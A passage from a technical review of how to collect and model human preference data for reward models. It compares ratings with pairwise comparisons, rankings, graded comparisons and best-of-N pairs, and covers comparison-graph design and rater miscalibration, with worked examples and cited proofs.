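| Noise in a comparison | Error ratio, same number of answers | Error ratio, same number of items read |
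|---|---|---|
| σ² = 2σ_c² (silent scoring) | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| σ² = 1.27σ_c² | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| σ² = σ_c² | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| σ² = 0.64σ_c² | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 3.14 in the first row is the product of two losses. Reporting only the sign of the difference between two ratings loses a factor of 1.57. Taking the difference loses the other factor of 2, because it discards where both replies stand relative to the rest of the list. The right column is fairer if raters spend most of their time reading, as they probably do with long chatbot replies, and the left is fairer if most of their effort goes into deciding on a number. Shah and colleagues timed both formats in their crowd experiments.

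A developer can check the noise levels with a pair of replies whose true scores differ by σ_c. Sorting such a pair by its ratings gives the right order 76% of the time. Direct comparisons need to be right more than 81% of the time to outperform ratings per answer, and almost 90% of the time to outperform them per item read.

### Larger gaps and other noise

Larger gaps between true scores move the break-even point against comparisons. Suppose half the items in a long list have one true score and half have another. If the two groups are σ apart, break-even per answer falls from σ² = 1.27σ_c² to 1.08σ_c², and if they are 2σ apart, it falls to 0.77σ_c². The drop is moderate because half the comparisons are between items in the same group, where the sign of the difference is most informative.

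The same large-sample reasoning gives limits that hold for any true scores within the range. With B = σ, no gap exceeds 2σ, so a comparison under Thurstone's model keeps between 13% and 64% of the information in the exact number. For a long list, ratings are then better if σ_c is below 0.89σ, and comparisons are better if σ_c is above 1.95σ. The proven bounds for the same case are 0.004σ and 100σ. Most of the range the proof leaves undecided is therefore due to its loose constants, at least when there are enough answers for the large-sample formula to hold. The number of answers needed depends on the gaps and can be very large if some items almost always win.

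The break-even point also depends on the shape of the noise. If comparison errors follow the logistic curve of Bradley-Terry with the same standard deviation as before, the comparison-error variance at which the two methods break even for small gaps rises from 1.27σ_c² to 1.64σ_c². The logistic curve is steeper in the middle, so answers about close pairs are more informative. A developer who cannot tell the two curves apart in the data should therefore treat a variance ratio between 1.27 and 1.64 as favoring neither method.

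Later proofs support the use of large-sample formulas for maximum likelihood. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) derives the exact constant in the squared error and shows that maximum likelihood attains the best possible constant, while the spectral method, a popular faster algorithm, does not. The spectral method simulates a random walk that tends to move from losing items to winning ones, and scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) finds the same difference when the goal is to identify the k best items. Both algorithms need the same order of comparisons, but only maximum likelihood has the optimal constant. According to Fang and colleagues, a second step with suitable weights can make the spectral method as efficient as maximum likelihood. When choosing between formats, a weak algorithm can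 therefore make comparisons look worse than they are, especially if the noise levels are close to break-even.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

The best rate that comparisons can achieve is d²/n, and a poor choice of pairs gives a worse one. Suppose raters compare reply 1 with reply 2 and reply 2 with reply 3, but never reply 1 with reply 3. The learner then has to add two noisy gaps to estimate the gap between replies 1 and 3. In a chain of 100 replies, it has to add 99 noisy gaps to compare the first with the last.

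Shah and colleagues describe the choice of pairs with a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L. Each diagonal entry is the share of all comparisons that include a given item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share spent on that particular pair. For the chain of three replies,

L = ½ × [1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0, ½ and 3/2. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of errors in the scores and measures how much that pattern changes the gaps raters were asked about. The eigenvalue of zero belongs to adding the same amount to every score, which changes no gap. The ½ belongs to raising reply 1 and lowering reply 3 by the same amount. This pattern changes the compared gaps relatively little, so the answers reveal it poorly. The 3/2 belongs to raising replies 1 and 3 together and lowering reply 2 by twice as much, which changes both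 gaps a lot.

If raters report exact gaps, the summed squared error is

(σ²/n) × (the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues λ).

For the chain, the sum of the reciprocals is 2 + ⅔ = 2.67. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, both nonzero eigenvalues are 1 and the sum is 2, so the chain has a third more error for the same number of answers. The eigenvalues always add up to 2 because every comparison involves two items, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are equal. Comparing all pairs equally often makes them equal, so no other design has a lower error when the gaps are exact numbers. The same holds for plain comparisons when all gaps are small, since each answer then loses the same share of information.

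The next table applies the formula to five designs. A star compares every item with one reference item. A ring is a chain whose two end items are also compared with each other. A barbell splits the items into two halves and compares all pairs within each half, but only one pair across the halves. Each design spreads its answers evenly over the pairs it compares.

| Design | Error relative to all pairs, 10 items | Error relative to all pairs, 100 items |
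|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 17 |
| Barbell | 2.5 | 14 |
| Chain | 3.7 | 34 |

The star's error is at most twice that of comparing all pairs, so it is also proportional to d²/n. For the other three designs, the ratio to the all-pairs error grows in proportion to the number of items, so their error is proportional to d³/n. Items in the ring take part in exactly as many comparisons as items in the all-pairs design, so giving every item the same number of answers isn't enough to avoid this larger error.

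Comparing all pairs of 100 items takes at least 4,950 answers. A network called an expander achieves the same rate with far fewer pairs. In an expander, each item is compared with only a few others, but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest. Choosing partners at random usually produces one. If each of 100 items is compared with ten random others, there are only 500 pairs, and the error is roughly 12% higher than with all pairs for the same total number of answers. Shah and colleagues recommend such designs when the budget is small.

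They also tested the designs in simulations under Thurstone's model. The error was lowest for all pairs and the star and highest for the barbell and the chain, even when the true scores were chosen to be difficult for one of the good designs. They then had crowd workers compare circles by area, people by age and pairs of cities by distance. Each experiment divided 140 workers among five designs. All pairs did best and the chain did worst, but the results followed the theory less closely than in the simulations, as one would expect if real answers only roughly fit Thurstone's model.

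### What remains unproved about the designs

Less has been proved for plain comparisons than for exact gaps. For a chain, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. They conjecture that the sum of reciprocal eigenvalues also gives the right rate for comparisons, which would make the chain's worst-case error of order d³/n. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, improve the earlier lower bounds for all designs and confirm one direction of the conjecture.

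*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) nearly proves the other direction for Bradley-Terry when raters compare each pair many times. It treats every compared pair as an electrical resistor. The resistance between two items is high if only a long chain links them and low if many short chains do. The relative error in the estimated qualities scales with the square root of the network's resistance, and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Since resistance and the sum of reciprocal eigenvalues measure the same property of the network, this result supports the conjecture. However, the paper defines quality as e^w, so its error is not quite the error in the scores.

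The summed error can also be small when one item is badly estimated. Fang and colleagues describe bounds on the largest error in any single score. These bounds depend on the largest number of opponents any item has and on how well connected the comparison network is.

Comparisons between items that are far apart in quality are less informative, which the table ignores. A star therefore works well only if its reference item is of middling quality. Under Thurstone's model, a star whose reference lies 2σ above all the other items has almost five times the error of one whose reference is equal to them in quality. Comparing each item with others of similar quality avoids this problem, but if these comparisons form a single chain, the errors add up along it. The developer therefore wants pairs that are close in quality and well connected.

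## Proofs on richer answers: rankings, choices from a set and graded comparisons

A developer can get more out of each answer by showing raters K replies at a time, or by asking how strong their preference is. Either change could improve the rate at which error falls, which for comparisons is d²/n with d items and n answers, or it could only reduce the constant in front. Shah and colleagues extended their theorem to K-wise choices and found that for any fixed K the error is still of order d²/n, so only the constant changes. Their lower bound contains a factor of 1/K² and their upper bound a factor of K², so the theorem does not show whether a larger K helps.

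### What choices and rankings are worth

The constant is easy to calculate when all scores are equal and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model with σ = 1. If p is the list of probabilities with which a rater picks each of the K replies, the Fisher information in the choice is the matrix

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

and its diagonal adds up to 1 − 1/K. When raters see random sets of items, the summed squared error is inversely proportional to this total. The total is ½ for a comparison and ¾ for naming the best of four replies, so the choice is worth 1.5 comparisons. Its value never reaches 2, however many replies the rater looks through.

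Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a chain of choices, so a ranking of four replies combines the totals for choosing from four, three and two replies, which add up to ¾ + ⅔ + ½ = 1.92. The ranking is worth 3.83 comparisons, although it orders six pairs. For K replies the total is K − (1 + ½ + … + 1/K), which agrees with the formula that *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derives for equal scores. The table gives the value of one answer in comparisons.

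| Replies shown | Naming the best | Ranking them all | Pairs the ranking orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.83 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 8.81 | 21 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 45 |

The maximum number of bits in a choice from K replies keeps rising with K, but the number of pairwise comparisons that the choice is worth levels off. When ten replies are about equally good, each loses about nine times out of ten, so a loss is very weak evidence against a reply.

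Research on finding the best item shows the same pattern. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), the learner must find, with probability 1 − δ, an item within ε of the best (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If raters name the winner of each set, the number of answers needed is of order (d/ε²) ln(1/δ) for sets of any size, the same as with comparisons. Having raters rank the top few items reduces this number. In *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019), the learner is also penalized for showing poor items while it learns. The lowest achievable penalty is inversely proportional to the number of places that raters rank and does not depend on the size of the set.

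Rankings can change the rate if the number of items in each ranking, K, grows with the total number of items, d. Hajek and colleagues prove that n rankings of K randomly assigned items give a summed error of order d²/(nK), up to a factor of log d. This is the familiar d²/n when K is fixed, and d/n when every rater ranks all d items.

Much of that gain comes from reading more replies. Per reply read, a ranking of four is worth 1.92 times as much as a comparison, and even a ranking of a thousand is worth less than four times as much. Hajek and colleagues simulated 1,024 items and shortened the lists while keeping the total number of ranked items fixed. Replacing the longest lists with pairs multiplied the error by about 4 when all scores were equal, and by about 6 when they ranged from −2 to 2. The increase was probably larger for spread-out scores because comparing two distant items reveals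 little about their gap, whereas a long ranking also orders each item against close neighbours.

The same paper considers a hypothetical learner that sees the rater's noisy scores directly instead of only their order. When the items' underlying scores are equal, a comparison keeps 25% of the information in those noisy scores, a ranking of four keeps 48% and a ranking of ten keeps 71%. A long ranking therefore provides most of the information that ratings with the same errors would.

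### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A learner can fit the full Plackett-Luce likelihood to a ranking, or it can split the ranking into all its pairs and fit Bradley-Terry as if each pair were a separate answer (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026). OpenAI split its rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that both methods converge to the true reward when it is a weighted sum of known features. They also show that the full likelihood has the lower variance once there are enough rankings.

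Their bounds for a finite number of rankings favour splitting instead. The bound on the error of the full likelihood grows with K², while the bound for splitting does not depend on K. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis of the full likelihood. That seems right, because in a calculation with four replies the full likelihood does better, though only slightly.

Suppose 100 raters each rank the same four replies, whose true scores are equal. A learner that splits the rankings into pairs has 600 of them and, if it treats them as independent, reports a standard error of 0.141 for the gap between any two replies. The true standard error is 0.183, because pairs from the same ranking overlap. Fitting the full likelihood of the rankings reduces it to 0.177. Splitting therefore needs only about 6% more rankings for the same accuracy, but treating the pairs as independent makes the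 learner badly overconfident. With rankings of K replies, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the reported variance, or about 3.7 times when K is ten.

Splitting bases a reply's credit on how many other replies it beats, so credit falls in equal steps from first place to last. The full likelihood gives the four places credits of 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the step from third place to last is three times as large as the step from first to second. This follows from the skewed Gumbel errors in the Plackett-Luce model. Unusually high errors are fairly common and can put a mediocre reply first, but unusually low errors are rare, so finishing last is strong evidence of a low score.

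If raters' errors are normal instead, first and last place are equally good evidence, and splitting a ranking into pairs becomes the better method. For small gaps, it keeps 99.8% of the information in a ranking of four, while the Plackett-Luce likelihood keeps 94%. A developer who does not know the shape of the errors has little reason to prefer either method for short rankings. Zhu and colleagues confirmed their result in simulations with rankings of four and nine, where the full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin at nine. They generated the rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which favours the full likelihood.

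Splitting does more damage when the answer is not a full ranking. Suppose raters see the three replies from the running example, with scores of 7, 6 and 5, and name only the worst. The learner splits each answer into two pairs, with the named reply losing to each of the others. Even with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry estimates a gap of 1.52 between replies 1 and 2 and 1.05 between replies 2 and 3, although both true gaps are 1. If raters name the best reply instead, the same procedure recovers both gaps exactly.

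Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, set out which pairs a learner may keep when it splits an answer into pairs. If the answer shows whether each other item ranks above or below a given item, the learner may keep the pairs between that item and everything below it, as long as it gives them equal weight. A full ranking therefore yields every pair, while an answer that names only the worst reply yields none, because nothing ranks below that reply. If a rater names the best and the worst of four, the learner may keep only the three pairs that include the best.

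### Graded comparisons and ties

Grades cannot improve the rate, because even exact reports of the gap give an error of order d²/n. They can reduce the constant, especially where gaps are large. Developers sometimes collect grades and then discard them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but the company merged the top two for training and dropped the other two.

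Liu, Pan and colleagues propose to convert each grade to a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.5 for a tie and 0 for "worse". If p is the probability that the reward model assigns to reply 1 winning, the training loss for the pair is

−Z log p − (1 − Z) log(1 − p).

With Z restricted to 0 and 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The method relies on a condition called marginal unbiasedness:

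E[Z | prompt, reply 1, reply 2] = P(reply 1 beats reply 2).

The right-hand side is the share of the whole population that prefers reply 1. An individual rater's grades may be far from this share, as long as the average grade for each pair matches it.

Suppose 80% of people prefer reply 1. Plain comparisons satisfy the condition if 80% of answers are 1 and 20% are 0, which gives Z a variance of 0.16. With ties allowed, 60% of answers could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance drops to 0.06.

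The proof that grades help uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit pure noise. For n pairs it is

(1/n) E[sup over models h of Σ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, h)],

where ℓ(Zᵢ, h) is the loss of model h on pair i and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If some model's losses can line up with almost any pattern of random signs, the complexity is high, and a low training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new pairs.

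Tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability Z turns an unbiased grade Z into a valid plain comparison, so the plain comparison is the grade plus extra noise. The loss is linear in Z, so the loss at the grade is the average of the losses over the coin toss. Because the largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, the complexity with grades is at most the complexity with plain comparisons.

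The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which can be zero. If raters use only the two end grades, the condition can still hold, but the data are no better than comparisons. In the example with ties, the drop in variance would make one answer worth 2.7 comparisons. This is more than the 1.57 comparisons an exact report of a small gap is worth under Thurstone's model, because the raters in the example are unusually consistent: none ever grades reply 2 as better, even though a fifth of the population prefers it.

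Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They used a large reward model to calculate the probability that each reply wins, and sampled grades that meet the condition. The table shows the percentage of pairs the trained models ordered correctly in held-out data from the same dataset and in RewardBench, a separate test. Each figure is an average over five runs.

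| Training labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The differences on the same dataset are within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding a middle level improves accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, and two more levels add less than 1 point for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

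A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Including some ties raised accuracy on the same dataset by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. On RewardBench, ties helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every reply the same reward.

### When grades break the condition

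The sampled grades in these experiments are unbiased by construction, but human grades may be biased. The five-grade rater from the earlier example has σ = 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. If the learner converts this rater's grades to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the average grade at a true gap of 1 is 0.73, although the same rater would choose reply 1 in 84% of direct comparisons. The learner underestimates the gap by about 40%, both here and at a gap of 2. This error is fairly harmless because it shrinks all gaps by about the same factor and keeps the replies in order.

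Other violations reverse the order. Suppose six raters out of ten find reply 1 slightly better, and the other four find reply 2 much better. The average grade is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the learner ranks reply 2 higher even though most raters prefer reply 1. Some developers may want strong preferences to count for more, but the learned reward then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a reply, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

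More data does not remove this kind of bias. Liu, Pan and colleagues make the same point about models trained on another model's predictions: softer labels reduce the variance, but any bias in them adds to the final error. For human raters, they suggest putting numbers in the instructions, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. Raters then have to guess other people's opinions, which is a different task from judging the replies.

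*ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by the strength of the preference instead of assigning numbers to grades. It uses response times as the signal of strength and fits a Plackett-Luce model to the ranking. An extra element with a fixed score of zero, placed at the bottom of each ranking, pushes the predicted strengths above zero. The signal has to order the comparisons correctly, but it doesn't have to measure how much stronger one preference is than another.

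### Pairs built from the best of N replies

Developers often ask a judge, either a person or a program, to pick the best of N replies, then keep only one pair, which consists of the best reply and either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a Bradley-Terry learner learns from such pairs when the judge never errs.

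They start with a simpler case in which the rejected reply is a fresh draw from the model that generates the replies. The learned reward then converges to

log(P_best / P_base) + constant,

where P_base is the probability that the model generates the reply and P_best is the probability that it is the best of N. If each individual reply is rare, this is close to (N − 1) log F, where F is the share of generated replies that score no higher. The learned reward puts replies in the right order, but the distances between them depend on N and on their percentiles instead of the true gaps. Replies at the 90th and 45th percentiles end up 0.69 apart with N = 2 and 4.85 apart with N = 8. So do replies at the 10th and 5th percentiles, however similar their true scores are.

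When both replies come from the same set of N, the better one always wins, so the learner can keep lowering the Bradley-Terry loss by widening the gap between their rewards indefinitely. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the learner limits the size of the rewards, the result approaches the simpler case as N grows.

A larger N has two opposite effects on how many pairs the learner needs. It widens the margins (the gaps in the learned reward), so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse two replies. It also reduces the connectivity of the comparisons, because nearly every pair includes one of the best replies and those in the middle are rarely compared with one another. The network of comparisons becomes a star with the best reply at its centre, or a single link between the best and the worst if the developer rejects the worst. In the accuracy bound of Pukdee and colleagues, the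 error term is proportional to 1/(N²λ), where λ measures connectivity and can shrink exponentially as N grows. When it does, the fall in λ eventually outweighs the growth in N².

In their simulations, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate, and at 131,072 pairs it was more accurate than N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts with replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a larger N again helped with few pairs, but it was never less accurate than a smaller N, even with many pairs. With N = 16, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

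That saves effort only if the judge can pick out the best reply without much work, which is more plausible for images than for long texts. A person who finds the best of 16 replies through a knockout tournament makes 15 comparisons for each pair, so 2,048 pairs take 30,720 comparisons instead of 8,192. The larger N also requires twice as many generated replies.

A developer can also widen particular margins by changing which replies the model generates. The margin between two replies grows with the share of generated replies that fall between them. To teach a reward model to separate harmful replies from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues suggest generating more mediocre replies. On a safety dataset, increasing the share of low-scoring replies improved accuracy, and increasing the share of high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

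### Noise that rises with the number of items

All the values for choices and rankings assume that the noise σ stays the same as K grows. Shah and colleagues expect it to rise, because people can hold only a few items in mind, and they cite a recommendation to show no more than seven options. Their theorem lets σ depend on K but does not specify how. Since Fisher information is proportional to 1/σ², one can calculate how much σ must rise to cancel the advantage that choices and rankings have over comparisons when scores are equal.

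| Replies shown | Naming the best, per answer | Ranking, per answer | Ranking, per reply read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 53% | 25% |
| 4 | 22% | 96% | 38% |
| 7 | 31% | 197% | 59% |
| 10 | 34% | 276% | 68% |

The table has no "per reply read" column for naming the best because, on that measure, it is worse than a comparison for every K above 2, even if the noise does not rise. Rankings can tolerate a lot of extra noise if the budget limits the number of answers, but much less if raters spend most of their time reading.

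Some places in a ranking may also be noisier than others. In a ranking of four replies, 61% of the information comes from the order of the three below the top. If raters choose the best reply carefully but order the rest at random, the ranking is worth no more than a K-wise choice, which is worth 1.5 comparisons. The full likelihood then works poorly because it gives the most weight to the last place.

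For best-of-N data, a noisy judge removes the benefit of a large N. If the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model, P_best/P_base approaches a multiple of e^(w/σ) as N grows, so the margin between two replies levels off at their true gap divided by σ. Connectivity also stops falling, and beyond some point a larger N adds work but changes almost nothing else. If σ rises with N, the margins shrink again.

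A developer can check for rising noise by asking raters to order the same pair both on its own and within a larger set. Under Plackett-Luce, the two results should agree. If raters order a pair correctly 73% of the time when they see it alone but less than about 62% of the time within rankings of four, σ has roughly doubled, and each ranking gives less information than a single comparison.

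## Proofs when raters are biased or use different scales

Most of the calculations so far assume that raters use the scale the same way and differ only by random error. Real raters also differ systematically. One may never give more than a 7, while another gives a 9 to anything acceptable. These differences are called miscalibration, and collecting more ratings doesn't always remove them.

Suppose a rater scores a reply as w + b + ε, where b is the rater's own offset and ε is the usual random error, with σ_c = 1. If one rater scores the same reply 100 times, the average random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the offset does not shrink. If 100 raters score the reply once each, and their offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the offsets average out too, and the total error has a standard deviation of 0.22. The developer then needs five times as many ratings as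 without the offsets to reach the same precision. Miscalibration acts like extra noise when many randomly chosen raters score each item. It causes larger errors when each item has only a few raters and those raters differ between items.

Suppose two raters score the three replies from the running example. Rater A scores replies 1 and 2 and takes 3 points off each score, while rater B scores replies 2 and 3 and adds 2 points to each.

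| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater A | 4 | 3 | – |
| Rater B | – | 8 | 7 |
| Average rating | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

Both raters would put reply 1 first and reply 3 last, but the averages reverse that order. Comparisons from the same raters would recover the correct order, since A prefers reply 1 to reply 2 and B prefers reply 2 to reply 3. The averages would also give the correct order (6.5, 5.5 and 4.5) if both raters had scored all three replies.

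A learner can sometimes correct the scores. B gave reply 2 five points more than A did, and subtracting 5 from B's scores restores the right order. This correction is less reliable when raters also stretch or compress the scale. Suppose A scores replies 1 and 2 as 9 and 6, and B scores replies 1 and 3 as 8 and 7. If the learner lines up the two scales at reply 1, reply 2 is three points below it and reply 3 is only one point below, which wrongly ranks reply 3 above reply 2. Comparisons would correctly show that reply 1 is the best, but they would not show how replies 2 and 3 rank against each other.

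Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, model miscalibration by giving each rater a strictly increasing function f, so that the rater reports f(w) instead of an item's true value w. They note that corrections often fail because each rater supplies too few scores, and cite a programme chair of ICML, a machine learning conference, who found that normalising reviewers' scores did significant harm. Because f is strictly increasing, it preserves the order in which a rater ranks the items, and many researchers have concluded that this order is the only part of a rater's scores worth keeping.

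### Hidden thresholds

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) gives a proof that supports this conclusion. In its model, n items have random scores between 0 and 1, and each rater has a hidden, random threshold. The rater gives an item a 1 if its score is above the threshold and a 0 otherwise. Raters make no random errors and agree on the order of the items, so they differ only in how lenient they are.

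Suppose four items score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. A rater with a threshold of 0.45 puts the first two in a lower bin and the last two in an upper bin. The learner knows that everything in the upper bin beats everything in the lower bin, but not the order within each. A second rater with a threshold of 0.7 splits the upper bin. A third with a threshold of 0.95 puts every item in the lower bin, which adds no information. The learner has the full order only when a threshold lies between each pair of neighbouring scores.

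The expected number of raters needed to separate the items is infinite, even for two items. If the two scores differ by g and thresholds are uniformly distributed, each new rater separates them with probability g, so it takes 1/g raters on average. But g is random and can be tiny, and the average of 1/g is infinite. The probability that m raters all fail to separate the items is 2/(m + 2), because this is how often two of m + 2 random points are neighbours. Two raters are therefore enough half the time, but 98 raters still fail 2% of the time. If n items were evenly spaced instead, the expected number of raters would be only of order n log n.

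Since an exact ranking is out of reach, Villemaud and colleagues ask how good a ranking the learner can get from m raters. They add up how many places each item is from its true rank, in the worst order that the bins allow. Two items in the same bin add 2 to this error, and a bin of b items adds about b²/2. If scores and thresholds have the same distribution and m grows faster than n, the expected error is close to

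2n²/m.

In this model, the expected number of neighbouring pairs still in the same bin is n(n − 1)/(n + m). To keep the error constant as the number of items grows, the number of raters must grow as n². The next table illustrates this for 100 items.

| Raters | Unseparated neighbours, out of 99 pairs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

If raters compare items without error, a learner can order the items with far fewer answers than it needs from ratings. A standard sorting algorithm, which chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, orders 100 items with at most 573 comparisons, and the number grows as n log n. With ratings, 10,000 raters must each answer at least one question, and in practice several, because the learner has to find each rater's threshold. The paper's algorithm finds it by binary search over the bins, then asks the rater about every item in the bin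 that contains the threshold. This takes on the order of n² log n answers in total, according to an approximate argument that the paper's simulations support.

The learner needs most of these answers because it doesn't know the thresholds. Suppose it knew them all and could pick raters from a very large pool. It could start with a rater whose threshold is 0.5, then use raters at 0.25 and 0.75, and keep halving until every item had an interval to itself. For 100 items with evenly distributed scores, this takes about 800 answers, not many more than sorting takes.

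The cost is higher when thresholds lie in the wrong places. The error contains the factor

∫ f_X(y)²/f_Y(y) dy,

where f_X is the density of the scores and f_Y that of the thresholds. It equals 1 when the two match. If every item scores in the top tenth of the range while thresholds are spread evenly over all of it, the factor is 10, because only one rater in ten can tell any of the items apart.

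A scale with k levels has k − 1 thresholds. If these are independent random draws, one rater on such a scale gives as much information as k − 1 raters on a two-point scale. For 100 items, a five-point scale reduces the number of raters needed from 10,000 to 2,500, and a ten-point scale reduces it to about 1,100, but the number still grows as n². The gain from five points to ten is much larger here than in the Gaussian model with known cut points because the ratings have no random error, which leaves only differences between raters to separate items within the same step. If every rater had the same threshold, no number of two-point ratings could sort the items into more than two bins.

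Villemaud and colleagues expect noise or disagreement between raters to make ranking from ratings even harder. But noise also makes comparisons harder, and their figure of n log n comparisons assumes there is none. With 100 items, neighbouring scores are about 0.01 apart. If the noise in a comparison is σ = 0.1, a rater orders such a pair correctly only 54% of the time, and a learner needs about 420 comparisons to order it correctly with 95% probability. At that rate, checking all 99 neighbouring pairs would take over 40,000 comparisons. The large advantage of comparisons therefore depends on raters who can tell nearly identical items apart without error. A rater who compared two items by silently checking each against a threshold would call most close pairs a tie, and would be no more useful than one who gives ratings.

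### Raters who share one distorted scale

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where a learner only needs to choose well, not rank everything. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a state (such as a prompt), takes an action (such as a reply) and receives a reward. Here the learner works offline, so it has a fixed set of ratings or comparisons and cannot ask for more. Its loss is how much less reward it earns, on average, than the best possible choices would.

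Ji and colleagues model a rating as h(r, ε), where r is the true reward and ε is normal noise. The average rating, written h̄(r), must increase with r. This rules out an older model that adds a separate constant to each item's score, under which raters can consistently rate a worse reply higher and no amount of data helps. The paper's main example, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

h(r, ε) = r² + r²ε|ε|.

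Squaring turns rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03. The term ε|ε| makes very large errors more common than under a normal distribution.

To learn from ratings, the algorithm averages the ratings of each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is meant to stop it from choosing an action that looks good because of one lucky rating. The table gives the paper's main bounds on the loss.

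| Feedback | Conditions | Loss with n answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Most actions have very few ratings, and the learner knows only the variance of the noise | At least a constant |
| Ratings | Two actions with equal numbers of ratings | At least of order h̄⁻¹(1/√n), given as n^(−1/4) for the squared example |
| Comparisons | Raters follow Bradley-Terry with the true rewards | At most of order 1/√n |

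Halving a loss of order n^(−1/4) takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual 4 times. The bounds are less comparable than they look, which weakens the apparently clear advantage of comparisons.

The constant loss in the first row comes from a bandit with n² actions. Half the ratings go to the best action, and the rest are spread so that most other actions have no rating and hardly any has more than one. In the squared example, the largest error among these single ratings grows like log n, while the penalty grows only like √log n, so the learner eventually picks a bad action with one very lucky rating. With a fixed number of actions, this would stop happening as the data grew, because every action that appears in the data would collect many ratings. Ji and colleagues also prove that a larger penalty can avoid the failure if the shape of the noise is known. Their bound for comparisons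 grows with the number of actions, so it guarantees nothing when there are n² of them. The theorems therefore don't show that comparisons would succeed on this bandit.

A two-action example shows where the n^(−1/4) in the second row comes from. Suppose raters square the rewards, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the two actions have true rewards of 0 and n^(−1/4). Their average ratings differ by 1/√n. A learner with n/2 ratings of each action picks the worse one 31% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.31 × n^(−1/4).

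The paper's own proof uses rewards close to ½, where it doesn't work, because squaring hardly changes the gap there (0.50 and 0.51 become 0.2500 and 0.2601). The squared example also violates one of the paper's conditions, which requires a constant C such that

h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C h̄(r₁ − r₂).

For rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the left side is 101 times h̄(0.01), and the ratio grows without limit as the two rewards approach each other. Any bias that meets the condition keeps h̄(r) above some fixed multiple of r, which returns the bound to order 1/√n. The slower rate can therefore occur only when the bias almost erases the differences between poor actions and even the best action is poor.

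The third row assumes that raters compare the true rewards, without the distortion that affects their ratings. Its rate is good, but the constant in front can be very large. For a single prompt with 100 possible replies and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant includes a factor of about 22,000.

### Giving comparisons the same bias

Ji and colleagues then drop this assumption and let raters compare the distorted rewards h̄(r) under Bradley-Terry. In the example with true rewards of 0 and n^(−1/4), the rater now perceives a gap of 1/√n and prefers the better action with probability about ½ + 1/(4√n). The majority of n comparisons favours the worse action 31% of the time, the same as with ratings, so comparisons lose their faster rate when they share the bias.

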